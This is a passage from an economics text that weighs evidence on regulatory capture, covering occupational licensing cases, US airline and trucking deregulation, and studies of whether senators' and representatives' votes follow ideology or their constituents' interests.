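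The requirements that reduced the number of doctors, a four-year medical degree and two years of college beforehand, were also the ones most likely to improve their skill. Doctors in stricter states did not earn more, but Law and Kim had income data only for 1929 to 1932, when the Depression was disrupting everyone's earnings and states differed in just a few of their rules. The income finding is therefore weak evidence that licensing never raised doctors' pay.

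Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) provide a cleaner test in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. States and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and they compared deaths in childbirth before and after licensing. Licensing reduced maternal mortality by 7 to 8 per cent and may have modestly reduced infant mortality. They call this the strongest evidence so far that licensing can improve consumers' health. The result is inconsistent with the theory that licensing leaves quality unchanged.

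The result does not necessarily hold for modern licences, even in midwifery. Kiser (2024) studied births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Here, licensing gave families more choice of who could attend a birth.

### Teeth whitening and hair braiding

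North Carolina's dental board shows how practitioners can use a licensing law after it passes. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The other two were a hygienist elected by hygienists and a member of the public appointed by the governor. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 people without dental licences were offering the service at lower prices, and dentists complained to the board. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers.

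The state's dental law did not mention teeth whitening, but from 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the providers. As a result, non-dentists stopped offering the service in the state.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, charged the board with unlawfully suppressing competition. The board replied that it was exempt because it was a state agency. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. The Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates can claim the exemption only if the state actively supervises it. The ruling still allows practitioners to hold a majority of seats.

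The case is a very clear example of the agency claim, though "capture" is a slightly odd word for it, since state law had given dentists control of the board from the start. But the case also counts against a sweeping version of the claim, because a federal agency successfully challenged an organised profession for the benefit of people who wanted cheaper teeth whitening.

In hair braiding, the problem was that the original licence was too broad. Braiders who work in African styles generally use no chemicals or scissors, but many states required them to train as cosmetologists. Utah required 2,000 hours of cosmetology training, most of it irrelevant to braiding, until a federal judge ruled in 2012 that the state could not apply the rule to Jestina Clayton, a braider. Any real hygiene concern would justify a short course at most.

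The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that represents braiders, compared neighbouring Mississippi and Louisiana in *Barriers to Braiding* (2016). Mississippi only required braiders to register and follow basic hygiene rules, and had more than 1,200 registered braiders in 2012. Louisiana required 500 hours of training and had 32 licensed braiders. The gap probably exaggerates the number of jobs lost, since some Louisiana braiders must have worked without a licence, but having to work illegally also harms braiders. Most states have since stopped requiring a cosmetology licence for braiding.

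### Repeal and recognition of other states' licences

Full repeal is much rarer. Carollo and colleagues found that governments had permanently repealed fewer than 5 per cent of the regulations in their data, and legislatures made only a fraction of those repeals directly. Several came after the occupation had almost disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. States replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with full licensing. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons's *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015) found only eight cases of de-licensing in 40 years.

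Gordon Tullock's idea of a "transitional gains trap" helps explain why some licence holders defend a rule that has never made them better off. The first holders get most of the gain. Later holders have paid for their training and would lose that investment if the state opened the trade to everyone.

Some states have repealed licensing requirements and later restored them. Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983 and started again in 2013. Colorado ended its licences for funeral directors in 1983 but voted to restore them in 2024, after investigators found about 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home. Colorado's reversal is hard to attribute to funeral directors' self-interest, so the survival of a licence does not by itself prove capture.

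Reformers have had more success with narrower changes. Idaho, Nebraska and Ohio now require periodic reviews of licensing rules, and Mississippi has given its governor a role in reviewing them. In 2019 Arizona passed the first broad law to recognise licences from other states. A new resident who has held a licence in good standing for at least a year can generally get an Arizona licence for the same work without repeating the training. More than 20 states have since passed similar laws, though some recognise a licence only if the other state's requirements are about as strict as their own.

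Laws recognising out-of-state licences expose local practitioners to new competition, so a strict version of the interest-group claim would not have predicted their rapid spread. Some of the beneficiaries were organised, however. The Defense Department had long pressed states to recognise the licences of military spouses, who move often. The laws also leave the original barrier in place. An experienced barber can move to Arizona more easily, but someone new to the trade must still complete the training required there.

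## Airline and trucking deregulation

In 1978 and 1980 Congress removed most of the controls that had protected airlines and trucking companies from competition for about four decades, whereas states have rarely repealed occupational licences. Most of the companies and their unions opposed the changes, and much of the gain went to travellers who had never organised. The 1978 law passed seven years after Stigler published his theory, and economists who knew the theory had thought both industries unlikely to be reformed.

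### How the two agencies limited competition

In 1938, when the Depression had left many people doubtful about unregulated markets, Congress created the body that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). Airlines needed the board's permission to start or stop flying a route between states, and the board controlled their fares. *Economic Regulation* (1994), by Joskow, Noll and colleagues, explains that the board based fares on the average costs of the whole industry, which largely ruled out price competition even where several airlines flew the same route. From 1970 to 1974 the board refused to hear applications for new routes, even from existing airlines, and it encouraged airlines to agree to limit the number of flights. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* quotes an account of the board regulating the size of coach seats and the amount of meat in sandwiches, because airlines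 that could not compete on price were competing on comfort.

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railways, gained control of interstate trucking in 1935. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the official reason was a fear that cut-throat competition would destroy a young industry. Truckers needed the ICC's approval for each route and had to file their rates 30 days in advance, which gave competitors time to protest against price cuts. From 1948 truckers could also set rates jointly through "rate bureaus" without breaking antitrust law. The ICC typically rejected a newcomer if existing truckers could show that they would lose business to it.

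Thomas Gale Moore, an economist at the Hoover Institution, attributes the 1935 law to years of pressure from railways, state regulators and the ICC, all of which wanted to restrain trucks. Stigler had studied the same conflict by examining truck weight limits. But the truckers soon came to like being regulated. Mabley and Strack recall in *Deregulation* that before the reforms, the industry usually answered critics with some version of "Why tamper with success?"

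### Who collected the rents

The CAB's authority covered only flights between states, so airlines that flew only within California or Texas escaped it, and they charged much less. In 1975 a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, while one of the same length from Chicago to Minneapolis cost about $39. Heavy traffic and good weather in California explain some of the gap. But McDonnell notes that the intrastate airlines were also more profitable than the regulated ones. They must therefore have had lower costs, so the high regulated fares were not simply going into profit.

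A good deal of the money went on empty seats. The board fixed the fare but not the number of flights, and an airline that flew more often attracted more passengers. If a flight costs C to operate and has S seats, and the fare is p, it breaks even when it fills a fraction

L = C / (p × S)

of its seats. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $6,000. At a fare of $100 it needs 60 passengers to break even, and competing airlines will add flights until each carries about 60. If the board raises the fare to $120 to restore their profits, they will add more flights until each carries about 50. Passengers then pay more for emptier planes, and the airlines are no better off. Baily (1989), in *Summary of the Papers*, reports Peltzman's figures for what happened. Until the late 1960s, regulation was worth about 10 per cent of revenue to the airlines and their employees. The share of seats filled fell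 from 63 per cent in the 1950s to 48 per cent in the early 1970s, as this gain eroded.

Trucking companies bought and sold their operating rights, so the rent had a market price. The Cato Institute points out that nobody would pay for such a right if trucking earned only a competitive return. The ICC replied that the rights could not raise rates, because it did not count their value among the assets on which truckers were entitled to a return. This reply gets the causation backwards. The rights were valuable because rates were already high and newcomers could not enter the market. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, estimates their value at 15 to 20 per cent of revenue in the 1970s.

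Members of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, probably gained more than the owners. Peltzman cited estimates that unionised trucking workers earned a premium of more than 30 per cent, and that it was growing. Suppose a company has $10 million in revenue and operating rights worth $2 million. If investors expect a return of 10 per cent, the rights bring in about $200,000 a year. If half of the revenue goes on wages that are 30 per cent higher than they would otherwise be, the workers receive an extra $1.15 million a year. (The rate of return and the wage share are invented.)

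### From economists' studies to the two Acts

Economists had criticised these controls for years before Congress acted. John Meyer and others published a study of railway and truck regulation in 1959, and Richard Caves published one on airlines in 1962. In 1965, Michael Levine, a law professor who later worked at the CAB, compared California's airlines with the regulated ones.

In the 1970s inflation gave politicians a reason to use this research. Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter presented deregulation as a way to bring prices down. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the CAB, which his aide Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, helped to organise. The Hoover Institution lists five circumstances behind the airline reform: the hiring of Breyer, proposals that economists had already worked out, dissent inside the CAB, a growing consumer movement and a split among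 regulation's defenders. It adds that hardly anyone predicted these circumstances, except for the economists' proposals.

Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, thinks reformers probably could not have persuaded sceptics without the evidence of fares in California and Texas. Travellers could see the frequent flights and empty seats that regulation had given them but not the lower fares they were missing.

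The Civil Aeronautics Board began to loosen its control over airlines before Congress required it to. Under John Robson, chairman during the Ford administration, it allowed airlines to offer more discounts. In 1976 Robson told the Senate that the board's members unanimously supported a substantial reduction in their own powers. Alfred Kahn, the economist Carter appointed chairman in 1977, moved much faster. In *Deregulation*, Kahn (1990) recalls saying that he and his colleagues would scramble the airline eggs so thoroughly that nobody could unscramble them.

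The Airline Deregulation Act became law in October 1978, after the Senate passed its version by 83 votes to 9 and the House passed its own by 363 to 8. The law ended federal control of routes by the end of 1981 and of fares a year later, and it abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board from 1985. Safety rules, which a different agency administered, stayed in place. Most airlines and the unions had opposed deregulation, but United Airlines had broken with the others because the board kept refusing to let it enter new markets or leave old ones. Alfred Kahn, who had chaired the board, thought United's discontent contributed a great deal to the reform.

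The ICC changed more abruptly. It had defended detailed control of trucking until Carter's appointees began to let in more newcomers. The Motor Carrier Act of 1980 confirmed their policy, passing the Senate by 70 to 20 and the House by 367 to 13. The Act directed the ICC to encourage competition, though the ICC could still restrict entry and regulate rates. The truckers' association and the Teamsters campaigned against deregulation. Moore, in *Rail and Truck Reform*, says opponents warned of chaos, cut-throat competition and eventually a monopoly of a few large companies.

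Congress knew before the vote that deregulation might reduce truckers' wages. An ICC report had predicted a cut of 21 per cent in five years. In 1982 a jury convicted Roy Williams, by then president of the Teamsters, the truckers' union, and four other men of conspiring to bribe Senator Howard Cannon to block trucking deregulation. Prosecutors did not charge Cannon, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for airlines and trucking and had sponsored the 1980 trucking bill. He had also helped to pass airline deregulation, after initially being sceptical of it.

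The old system had more support than the final votes suggest. By the time Congress voted, the agencies had already opened much of each market, so voting no would not by itself have restored the former protection. Organised groups also supported trucking reform, including large manufacturers and retailers that paid to ship goods. Trucking is therefore a less clear example than airlines of unorganised consumers defeating an organised industry.

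### Fares, freight rates and wages

Airline fares fell after deregulation, but fuel prices and recessions make it hard to tell how much of the fall deregulation caused. Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1995 that fares were about 22 per cent lower than they would have been under continued regulation. Winston warns in *U.S. Industry Adjustment to Economic Deregulation* (1998) that many studies of deregulation only compare prices before and after, which is a weaker method.

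The trucking figures are weaker evidence. Econlib reports that rates for full truckloads fell by about 25 per cent after inflation between 1977 and 1982, and rates for smaller shipments by as much as 10 to 20 per cent. The recession of the early 1980s probably explains part of the decline. But in a survey, 77 per cent of shippers favoured deregulation, and shippers also reported better service.

Crandall's wage data suggest that some of the savings came out of workers' wages. The table shows how far average hourly earnings in each industry exceeded the average for private nonfarm workers.

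| Year | Trucking | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 32% | 59% |
| 1980 | 38% | 43% |
| 1984 | 26% | 39% |

Truckers' wage lead kept growing until 1980 and then fell by about a third. These averages include non-union workers, so they do not show exactly how much the Teamsters lost. But James Peoples, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, also reports that the union wage premium shrank significantly.

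The airlines did not obviously gain from deregulation. Kahn (1988), in *Surprises of Airline Deregulation*, admitted that most reformers had not been fully prepared for the price wars, bankruptcies and "generally dismal profit record" that followed. Low-cost airlines entered quickly, but most of the larger entrants failed or merged. The ten largest airlines' share of domestic traffic was about 90 per cent in 1978, fell until about 1985, and then rose above its 1978 level. Some of the later mergers reduced competition, and the Department of Transportation could have refused them.

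National figures can mislead, however, because passengers choose among the airlines on a particular route. As the big airlines spread across the country, more of them competed on the average route, and a much larger share of travellers flew on routes with at least three competitors in 1988 than in 1979. But competition weakened at some airports. Among passengers boarding at the largest airports, the share using an airport where one airline had at least half the traffic rose from 13 per cent in 1979 to 34 per cent in 1988.

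Small towns lost less service after deregulation than many people had feared. The Cato Institute reports that weekly departures from the smallest commercial airports hardly changed in the first years, and that departures from the next-smallest group fell by 3.5 per cent between 1977 and 1980. Commuter airlines with small propeller planes replaced the large carriers and often flew more frequently. Fares rose on the shortest and least busy routes. Congress had created a subsidy for small communities in 1978 to calm fears of lost service. This made the cost of serving them visible, whereas passengers on busy routes had unknowingly paid it through their fares under the old system.

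### Did better arguments defeat the industries?

In *The Politics of Deregulation*, Derthick and Quirk (1985) argue that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight." They credit a "politics of ideas" for the victory of a diffuse public interest over powerful companies and unions. Economists had argued almost unanimously for deregulation, and leaders in both parties adopted the cause and presented it as a benefit to the whole public. Reformers at the agencies then made changes on their own authority, which showed that deregulation worked and pushed Congress to act.

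Levine had earlier made a related argument that went further, listing facts that were hard to explain with any theory based on private interests. The industry was rich, organised and firmly opposed to deregulation. Many of those who gained were occasional travellers, while frequent business travellers may have lost some of the convenience that others had been subsidising. The CAB promoted its own abolition, although theories of bureaucracy assumed that agencies seek larger budgets and more power. Levine also thought it was not enough to call Kahn an unusual official. If organised interests choose the regulators, the theory has to explain why they allowed reformers to run the board for four years and why the career staff came to support reform.

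Levine proposed reviving a modified public-interest theory. He argued that Congress regulated airlines in 1938 because it sincerely but wrongly believed that the public would benefit, and that it corrected the mistake once people understood it. He cited the debates of the time, in which the senator managing the bill denied that it would keep out new airlines. Such speeches are weak evidence of motive, because a legislator who wanted to please the airlines would have said the same thing. Levine's theory fits the repeal better than it fits the forty years of regulation before it.

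Joskow and colleagues raise this problem of timing. If legislators had wanted to protect consumers all along, it is hard to see why they waited more than 15 years after the main studies appeared. The influence of economists' ideas also does not easily explain why some industries escaped reform. Economists were almost as critical of the sugar program, but Congress kept it. Their research may have been necessary for deregulation, but other conditions must have determined which industries were deregulated.

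### Did the rents disappear first?

*The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman 1989) compares two explanations for deregulation in seven industries. Under the economic theory of regulation, deregulation can occur when the rents from regulation become too small to give its beneficiaries much reason to defend it. Regulation can itself destroy these rents, as it did when airlines flew with empty seats. Under public-interest theory, deregulation should occur when the original market failure disappears.

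| Industry | What happened to the rents | Peltzman's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | Competition from trucks and costly obligations to shippers turned them into losses by the early 1970s | Fits the economic theory |
| Airlines | Extra flights and service used them up by 1978 | Fits the economic theory |
| Trucking | The union premium was large and still growing | Does not fit |
| Long-distance telephone | Microwave technology threatened them and also ended the need for a single provider | Fits public-interest theory better |
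| Stockbroking | Rivalry in services and trading outside the exchange eroded the gains from fixed commissions | Fits the economic theory |
| Banking | Limits on interest rates drove depositors to unregulated firms | Fits the economic theory |
| Oil | The foreign price rises of the 1970s upset the balance between producers and consumers | Consistent with the economic theory |

The five cases out of seven that fit the theory are not equally demanding tests. The railways supported deregulation, and the limits on interest rates were hurting the banks, so a theory in which industries get what they want easily explains both reforms. It is harder for the theory to explain cases in which an organised industry fought the reform and lost. Trucking is one, and Peltzman conceded that it counts against the theory. He noted that trucking companies were doing less well than their workers, but did not think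 this was enough to reconcile the case with the theory. He also pointed out that trucking offers little support for public-interest theory, since there had never been much evidence of a market failure for regulation to correct.

The dispute over airlines is about facts as well as theory. Levine and Roger Noll, the economists who commented on Peltzman's paper, argued that the airlines' gains from regulation were rising when Congress acted. They also said that the railways had lost money for years before reform, which leaves the timing of the reform unexplained. Noll further objected that Peltzman had compared only two theories and ignored others, including work on how majority voting can overturn an established policy.

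Even if airline profits were low, Peltzman's explanation does not account for the airlines' opposition to deregulation. Companies that gained nothing from regulation should have been indifferent to losing it. The airlines probably opposed deregulation because they had bought planes and signed labour contracts suited to a protected market, and expected competition to turn small profits into losses. The bankruptcies of the 1980s suggest this fear was reasonable. But if the airlines expected losses, they still had plenty to defend, which weakens the claim that they lost the political fight because they had stopped caring.

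When profits fell, the board froze new routes and encouraged airlines to cut flights together, as an agency serving its industry would. These measures might have restored the airlines' rents if the board had kept them up, but McDonnell argues that they made its protection of airlines obvious when trust in government was already low. His account builds on the political scientist Barry Weingast's work and holds that an agency stays captured only while the arrangement also suits elected officials. He concludes that both economists and economics mattered. This combined explanation fits the airline case better than either cause alone, and it makes capture depend on what the public notices.

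Crandall's evidence from other industries gives Peltzman more support. He observed that Congress had deregulated only where the owners' rents were small. By his estimate, owners lost a negligible amount in airlines and perhaps $400 million in trucking. Congress left television broadcasting alone, where rents exceeded the replacement cost of the industry's physical assets, and it strengthened the protection of American shipping. Crandall had to explain separately why the Teamsters could not save their own large rent. He suggested that unions had been losing strength since the 1950s, and that the Teamsters' poor standing within the labour movement left them with fewer allies. That may be right, but it would mean that something other than the size of the rent decided the outcome.

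### Truckers in the states

The 1980 Act applied only to trucking between states. In *The economic theory of regulation and trucking deregulation*, Teske, Best and Mintrom (1994) used data from all fifty states to study the state controls that remained. They concluded that, a decade after federal reform, truckers still captured most state regulators and kept their monopoly rents. A few states, such as Delaware and New Jersey, had never regulated trucking in this way, and Arizona, Maine and Wisconsin stopped in 1982. About 42 others continued until the mid-1990s.

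The economics of trucking were the same within states as between them, and state officials could read the same research as members of Congress and see that interstate rates had fallen. Good ideas and evidence that they worked were therefore not enough to bring about deregulation. Public attention may explain the difference. Kennedy's hearings and a president's campaign against inflation drew attention to federal regulation that a state commission's rate case seldom gets. Downs's rationally ignorant voter would notice the federal debate much sooner than the state rate case.

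Congress ended most of the state controls in 1994, with a provision in an aviation law that barred states from regulating truckers' prices, routes and services. Organised companies helped bring this about. In 1991 a federal court had ruled that California could not regulate Federal Express because it counted as an air carrier, and rival delivery companies such as UPS wanted the same freedom. The 1994 law is therefore weaker evidence of a public-spirited Congress than the 1980 Act.

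Trucking is the clearest evidence against the strong thesis, because a well-organised group lost a large and growing rent. Airlines are the strongest evidence against the agency claim, because the CAB asked Congress to take away its powers while most of its industry objected, which a captured board should not do. Neither case refutes a weaker theory in which organised groups keep their rents until a crisis or an ambitious politician draws attention to them. That theory allows for reform but gives little help in predicting when it will come. Airline passengers paid higher fares for 40 years before deregulation, and intrastate shippers in most states waited almost 15 years longer than interstate shippers for the same kind of control to end.

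## Votes on strip mining: ideology against constituents' economic interests

The truckers' defeat may mean that many legislators vote for what they believe in, whatever organised interests offer them. Economists tested this in the 1980s using votes on strip mining. The issue suited the test because researchers could measure what a federal law would cost each state, and because many people with no money at stake cared about it.

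### The 1977 law and who stood to gain or lose

Strip miners reach coal by removing the soil and rock above it instead of tunnelling. Surface mining produced 64 per cent of American coal in 1978, up from 19 per cent just after the Second World War. It can leave bare land, silted rivers and acid drainage, and on the steep slopes of Appalachia it can cause landslides. Congress began hearings on the problem in 1971. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1979), President Ford vetoed a strip-mining bill in 1975 because he expected it to eliminate jobs and reduce coal production, and President Carter signed a somewhat weaker version in August 1977. The Office of Surface Mining's *Chronology of Major SMCRA-Related Events* describes the 1977 law as the first federal environmental law to regulate a particular industry instead of a type of pollution.

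The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act requires mining companies to restore land to roughly its original shape and productivity, replant it and keep acid and sediment out of streams. It bans surface mining in national parks and allows it on prime farmland only if the land can later yield as much as before. *The Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation of Coal Strip Mining* (Kalt 1983) works out how the law would affect each group with a stake in coal, with costs in 1981 dollars.

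| Group | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Surface coal producers | Extra costs of $5.44 a ton in Appalachia, $2.56 in the Midwest and $0.41 in the West |
| Underground coal producers | Higher coal prices as surface mining shrinks, minus a tax of 15 cents a ton and some new rules |
| Coal users, mainly power companies and other industry | Higher coal prices |
| Neighbours, hunters, anglers, hikers and people who wanted the land left alone | Less damage to land and water |

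The cost estimates were also political. The federal office in charge of the law estimated its cost in Appalachia at $2.54 a ton, and a committee of two mining associations said this was too low by $7.65 to $20.15. Kalt relied mainly on a guide written for investors, reasoning that people pay more for accurate numbers when their own money depends on them. He found that the law's national costs slightly exceeded its benefits, though the margin was probably too small to be sure of, and that the law moved a lot of wealth, most likely from poorer people to richer ones.

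Underground producers, most of them in Appalachia, had a motive to support the law because cheap surface coal from the West threatened their position. But the law did little to restrain western mines. It added only 41 cents a ton to their costs, though it also kept them out of some farming valleys, and it burdened strip miners in Appalachia most. A senator could have voted for it either to help underground mines or to protect the hills, so the vote alone is not evidence of which motive the senator had.

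### Kalt and Zupan's test

Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan tried to separate these motives in *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984). They scored senators on how often they took the stricter side in the roll-call votes on the strip-mining bill, then tried to predict the scores from the interests of each senator's state, such as the size of its surface and underground coal industries, its use of coal for electricity, and its numbers of hunters, anglers and members of environmental groups. These interests helped predict the scores but left much of the difference between senators unexplained.

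Kalt and Zupan measured ideology with the ratings that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. Adding these ratings greatly improved the predictions of senators' votes on strip mining. Votes on moral and social questions unrelated to coal also helped predict the strip-mining votes, which is hard to explain if senators were weighing only their states' coal interests.

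An environmental rating can reflect constituents' interests as well as a senator's beliefs, however, because a senator from a coal state may vote against many environmental bills to please the same employers. Kalt and Zupan therefore also used a measure that kept only the part of the rating that constituents' interests could not explain. The method has two steps, shown here with invented numbers.

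Suppose that coal's share of a state's income, X, is the only interest that matters. The first step finds the average relation between X and senators' environmental ratings:

expected rating = 80 − 2X.

If coal provides 10 per cent of a state's income, its senators should have ratings of 60. One of them actually has a rating of 85 and the other 40, so their remainders are +25 and −20. The second step uses both the interest and the remainder to predict how often a senator votes for stricter mining rules:

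percentage of strict votes = 70 − 3X + 0.8 × remainder.

Constituents' economic interests alone predict 40 per cent for both senators. Adding the remainder changes the prediction to 60 per cent for the first and 24 per cent for the second. If adding it brings predictions much closer to the real votes, the remainder contains something important. Kalt and Zupan thought it was mostly ideology.

### What the remainder may contain

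The remainder contains everything affecting a senator's votes that the researcher failed to measure. Suppose the state in the example also has a large tourist trade that depends on clean rivers, and the researcher left it out of the first step. If both senators served their state faithfully, their ratings would be above 60, and the researcher would mistake this for conviction. Adding more interests to the first step helps, but it is always possible to think of another.

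Peltzman (1984), in *Constituent Interest and Congressional Voting*, argued that earlier studies had also measured the wrong constituents. A senator doesn't need the votes of the whole state. If the first senator in the example depends on suburbs and university towns and the second on mining counties, both can serve the people who elected them and still vote in opposite ways. Peltzman therefore accounted for the economic differences between each senator's supporters and opponents, which removed much of the apparent neglect of constituents. Constituents' economic interests also predicted votes better on important questions than on minor ones, as we would expect if senators depart from those interests mainly when few people will notice.

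Peltzman's correction also has a weakness. Educated suburban voters may want strict mining rules because of their beliefs, even if the rules make their electricity more expensive. A link between the supporters' education or income and the senator's votes may then reflect an ideology that the senator and supporters share. Peltzman's results are better evidence that senators represent their supporters than that those supporters are motivated by money.

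Past votes do not settle whether legislators follow ideology or their constituents' economic interests either. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed that a legislator's position on a left–right scale, estimated from earlier votes, correctly predicts more than 80 per cent of later ones. But a senator with no convictions would also vote consistently if the state kept the same industries for twenty years.

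### Senators from the same state

Senators from the same state have the same constituents, so comparing their votes controls for every statewide interest, including unmeasured ones. Robert Higgs used this to calculate a minimum for how often senators vote against their constituents. When a state's two senators disagree on a bill, one of them must be voting against the majority of the state. If they disagree on 30 per cent of bills, at least 15 per cent of their votes go against their constituents. The true figure could be higher, because both may be voting against the majority when they agree.

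Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, went further and estimated how much weight senators give to different influences. In simplified form, his model is

V = w₁S + w₂P + w₃Z,

where V is the senator's voting record, S is what voters in the state want, P is the position of the national party and Z is the senator's own ideology. The weights add up to one. Two senators of the same party from the same state share S and P, so a difference between their records comes from Z. Changes in one senator's record over time, as the voters or the party shift, help to identify the other weights.

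Levitt found that voters' preferences get only a quarter of the weight in how senators vote. If a state's voters moved 20 points to the left on a 100-point scale, their senator would move about 5. The party line had some influence, and the senator's own ideology was the most important factor. This is evidence against models in which both parties compete for the median voter.

Levitt's estimate needs no direct measure of ideology, which avoids much of the trouble with Kalt and Zupan's ratings, but it assumes that a senator's ideology stays fixed over the years. It would therefore count a senator's career-long loyalty to one coal company as ideology. Levitt also relied only on roll-call data, so he had to infer what voters wanted from how legislators voted. Errors in that inference could make the weight legislators gave to voters' wishes look too small.

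### Representatives after close elections

If legislators trade policy for votes, those in danger of losing should compromise more than those who are safe. But safe and endangered members come from different kinds of district, so comparing them directly proves little. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, solved this problem by studying House elections between 1946 and 1995 that one party had barely won. Chance largely decides such elections. The districts that Democrats narrowly won were like those that Republicans narrowly won in income, racial composition, location and every other characteristic the researchers examined. The winning party, however, has the advantage of holding the seat at the next election.

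Where Democrats hold that advantage, competition for votes should move both parties' candidates to the left. The Democrat can afford to be more partisan, and the Republican has to offer more of a compromise. Lee and his co-authors measured voting records with the scores of Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that rates members from 0 to 100. After a narrow Democratic win, the district's representative in the following Congress scored 21.2 points higher on average than after a narrow Republican win. Some of this gap would exist even if no candidate changed position, simply because Democrats were more likely to win again. The researchers therefore divided it in two:

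total gap = (difference between the parties × change in the chance of a Democratic win) + change in candidates' positions.

Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from comparable districts, and a narrow Democratic win raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points. Multiplying these gives 22.8 points, slightly more than the whole gap in scores after that next election. The change in candidates' positions was therefore about −1.6 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters chose which candidate went to Washington but had no detectable influence on what either candidate would do there. Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, got the same result with newer statistical methods and elections up to 2012.

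Daniel Albouy challenged this interpretation in a Senate study also called *Do voters affect or elect policies?* (2011). He found a similar result for senators, but he also found that they moderate their votes as their next election approaches, which they would have no reason to do if voters could not influence them. He explains the similar result by arguing that junior members prefer to vote more extremely than senior ones. Members in weaker electoral positions in these studies are often newcomers, so this preference can hide the moderating effect of their weakness. Electoral pressure therefore probably has a small effect on how members vote.

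Lee and colleagues also warn against concluding that the House fails to represent the public. Voters still choose between the candidates, and party members may have shaped that choice in primary elections. The result does count against Downs's theory, in which politicians adopt policies only to win votes. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of money, because donors who helped a like-minded candidate win a primary would not need to change any legislator's vote.

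### Mortgage defaults and bank money in 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 gave economists a more precise measure of constituents' interests than coal reserves. In July the House voted 272 to 152 for a bill to help struggling homeowners refinance their mortgages, with up to $300 billion in federal guarantees. Only three Democrats opposed it, so nearly all the variation to explain was among Republicans, 45 of whom supported it. In September the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system by 228 votes to 205, then passed a revised version by 263 to 171 four days later.

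Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2010), in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis*, found that representatives were more likely to support the mortgage bill if defaults had risen sharply in their districts, especially where elections were competitive. Representatives responded more to defaults among voters of their own party, which supports Peltzman's point about whom legislators represent. In a 2009 draft, Mian and colleagues report that defaults on other kinds of debt, which the bill did not address, had no effect on votes. If general hardship in a district or sympathy for people in debt had driven the votes, those defaults would probably have had an effect too.

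Representatives who had received more campaign money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue. Politicians with a personal financial stake in the rescue were also more likely to support it. The link with donations fits the legislator claim, but the industry may have given to members who already agreed with it. A yes vote was also easy to defend as serving the public interest, since many economists feared a collapse without the rescue.

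Ideology still mattered a great deal. Mian and colleagues found that conservative representatives responded less both to their constituents, including those losing their homes, and to special interests such as banks. They suggest that ideology lets politicians commit themselves against intervention even in a severe crisis.

### Legislators' votes compared with referendums

All these studies had to infer what constituents wanted. Matsusaka (2025) had a direct measure, because some American states hold referendums on laws that their legislatures have already voted on. He compared each state legislator's vote on a law with how the legislator's district voted on the same law. The data cover 4,094 legislators' votes on 32 laws in nine states, according to a draft (Matsusaka 2024). Legislators' ideology was the main explanation of their votes, and constituents' opinion came second.

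Legislators also did not reliably vote with their districts more often when elections were competitive, term limits were absent or the media paid more attention. If fear of losing office made legislators follow their districts, at least some of these conditions should have had an effect. Matsusaka concludes that representation works mainly through selection, with voters choosing people who already think as they do. Laws that reach a referendum are unusual, since some get there only because opponents gathered signatures against them, and a campaign can change voters' minds after the legislature has voted. But the result agrees with the evidence from Congress, which relies on a very different measure.

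### What this means for the legislator claim

The evidence on legislators' votes in general mostly counts against the claim that they trade policy for money and electoral support. Levitt's study and the evidence from close elections are harder to dismiss than Kalt and Zupan's study, because neither depends on listing every interest in a state. The claim has stronger support on single bills with large and visible stakes, as in 2008.

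Constituents' economic interests also explain votes better when the vote is on a detail of a bill. In 1977 the Senate voted on a "local coal" amendment to the Clean Air Act, which did nothing to clean the air and only protected producers of high-sulphur coal. Senators divided by the kind of coal their regions produced, and their environmental ideology made no difference. The same Senate had voted on strip mining largely along ideological lines. A left–right scale built from hundreds of roll calls can therefore make Congress look more principled than it is, because a clause worth a great deal to one industry may be the subject of only one vote, or none.

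A senator who votes from conviction may also fail to represent his constituents. If he opposes strip mining on principle when most people in his state want the mines, no coal company has bought him, but he is imposing his own values on his constituents. They can replace him only once every six years, in an election that is also about many other issues.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a senator may vote against the majority for reasons other than conviction. Suppose three separate groups each make up 20 per cent of a state's voters, and each cares about only one issue, on which everyone else mildly disagrees with it. A senator who sides with all three groups wins 60 per cent of the vote while opposing the majority on every issue, trading policy for votes exactly as Downs described. Higgs's method would count the senator's three votes as failures of representation, and a researcher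 who knew only the majority's opinions might attribute them to ideology.

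## Campaign contributions and why there is so little money in politics

The legislator claim is that members of Congress trade policy for money as well as for votes. In 1972 Gordon Tullock, one of the economists who first described rent seeking, pointed out that surprisingly little money was involved. American campaigns were spending about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions. If donors were buying policy and earning a normal profit on it, $200 million should have bought at most $250 million to $300 million of benefits.

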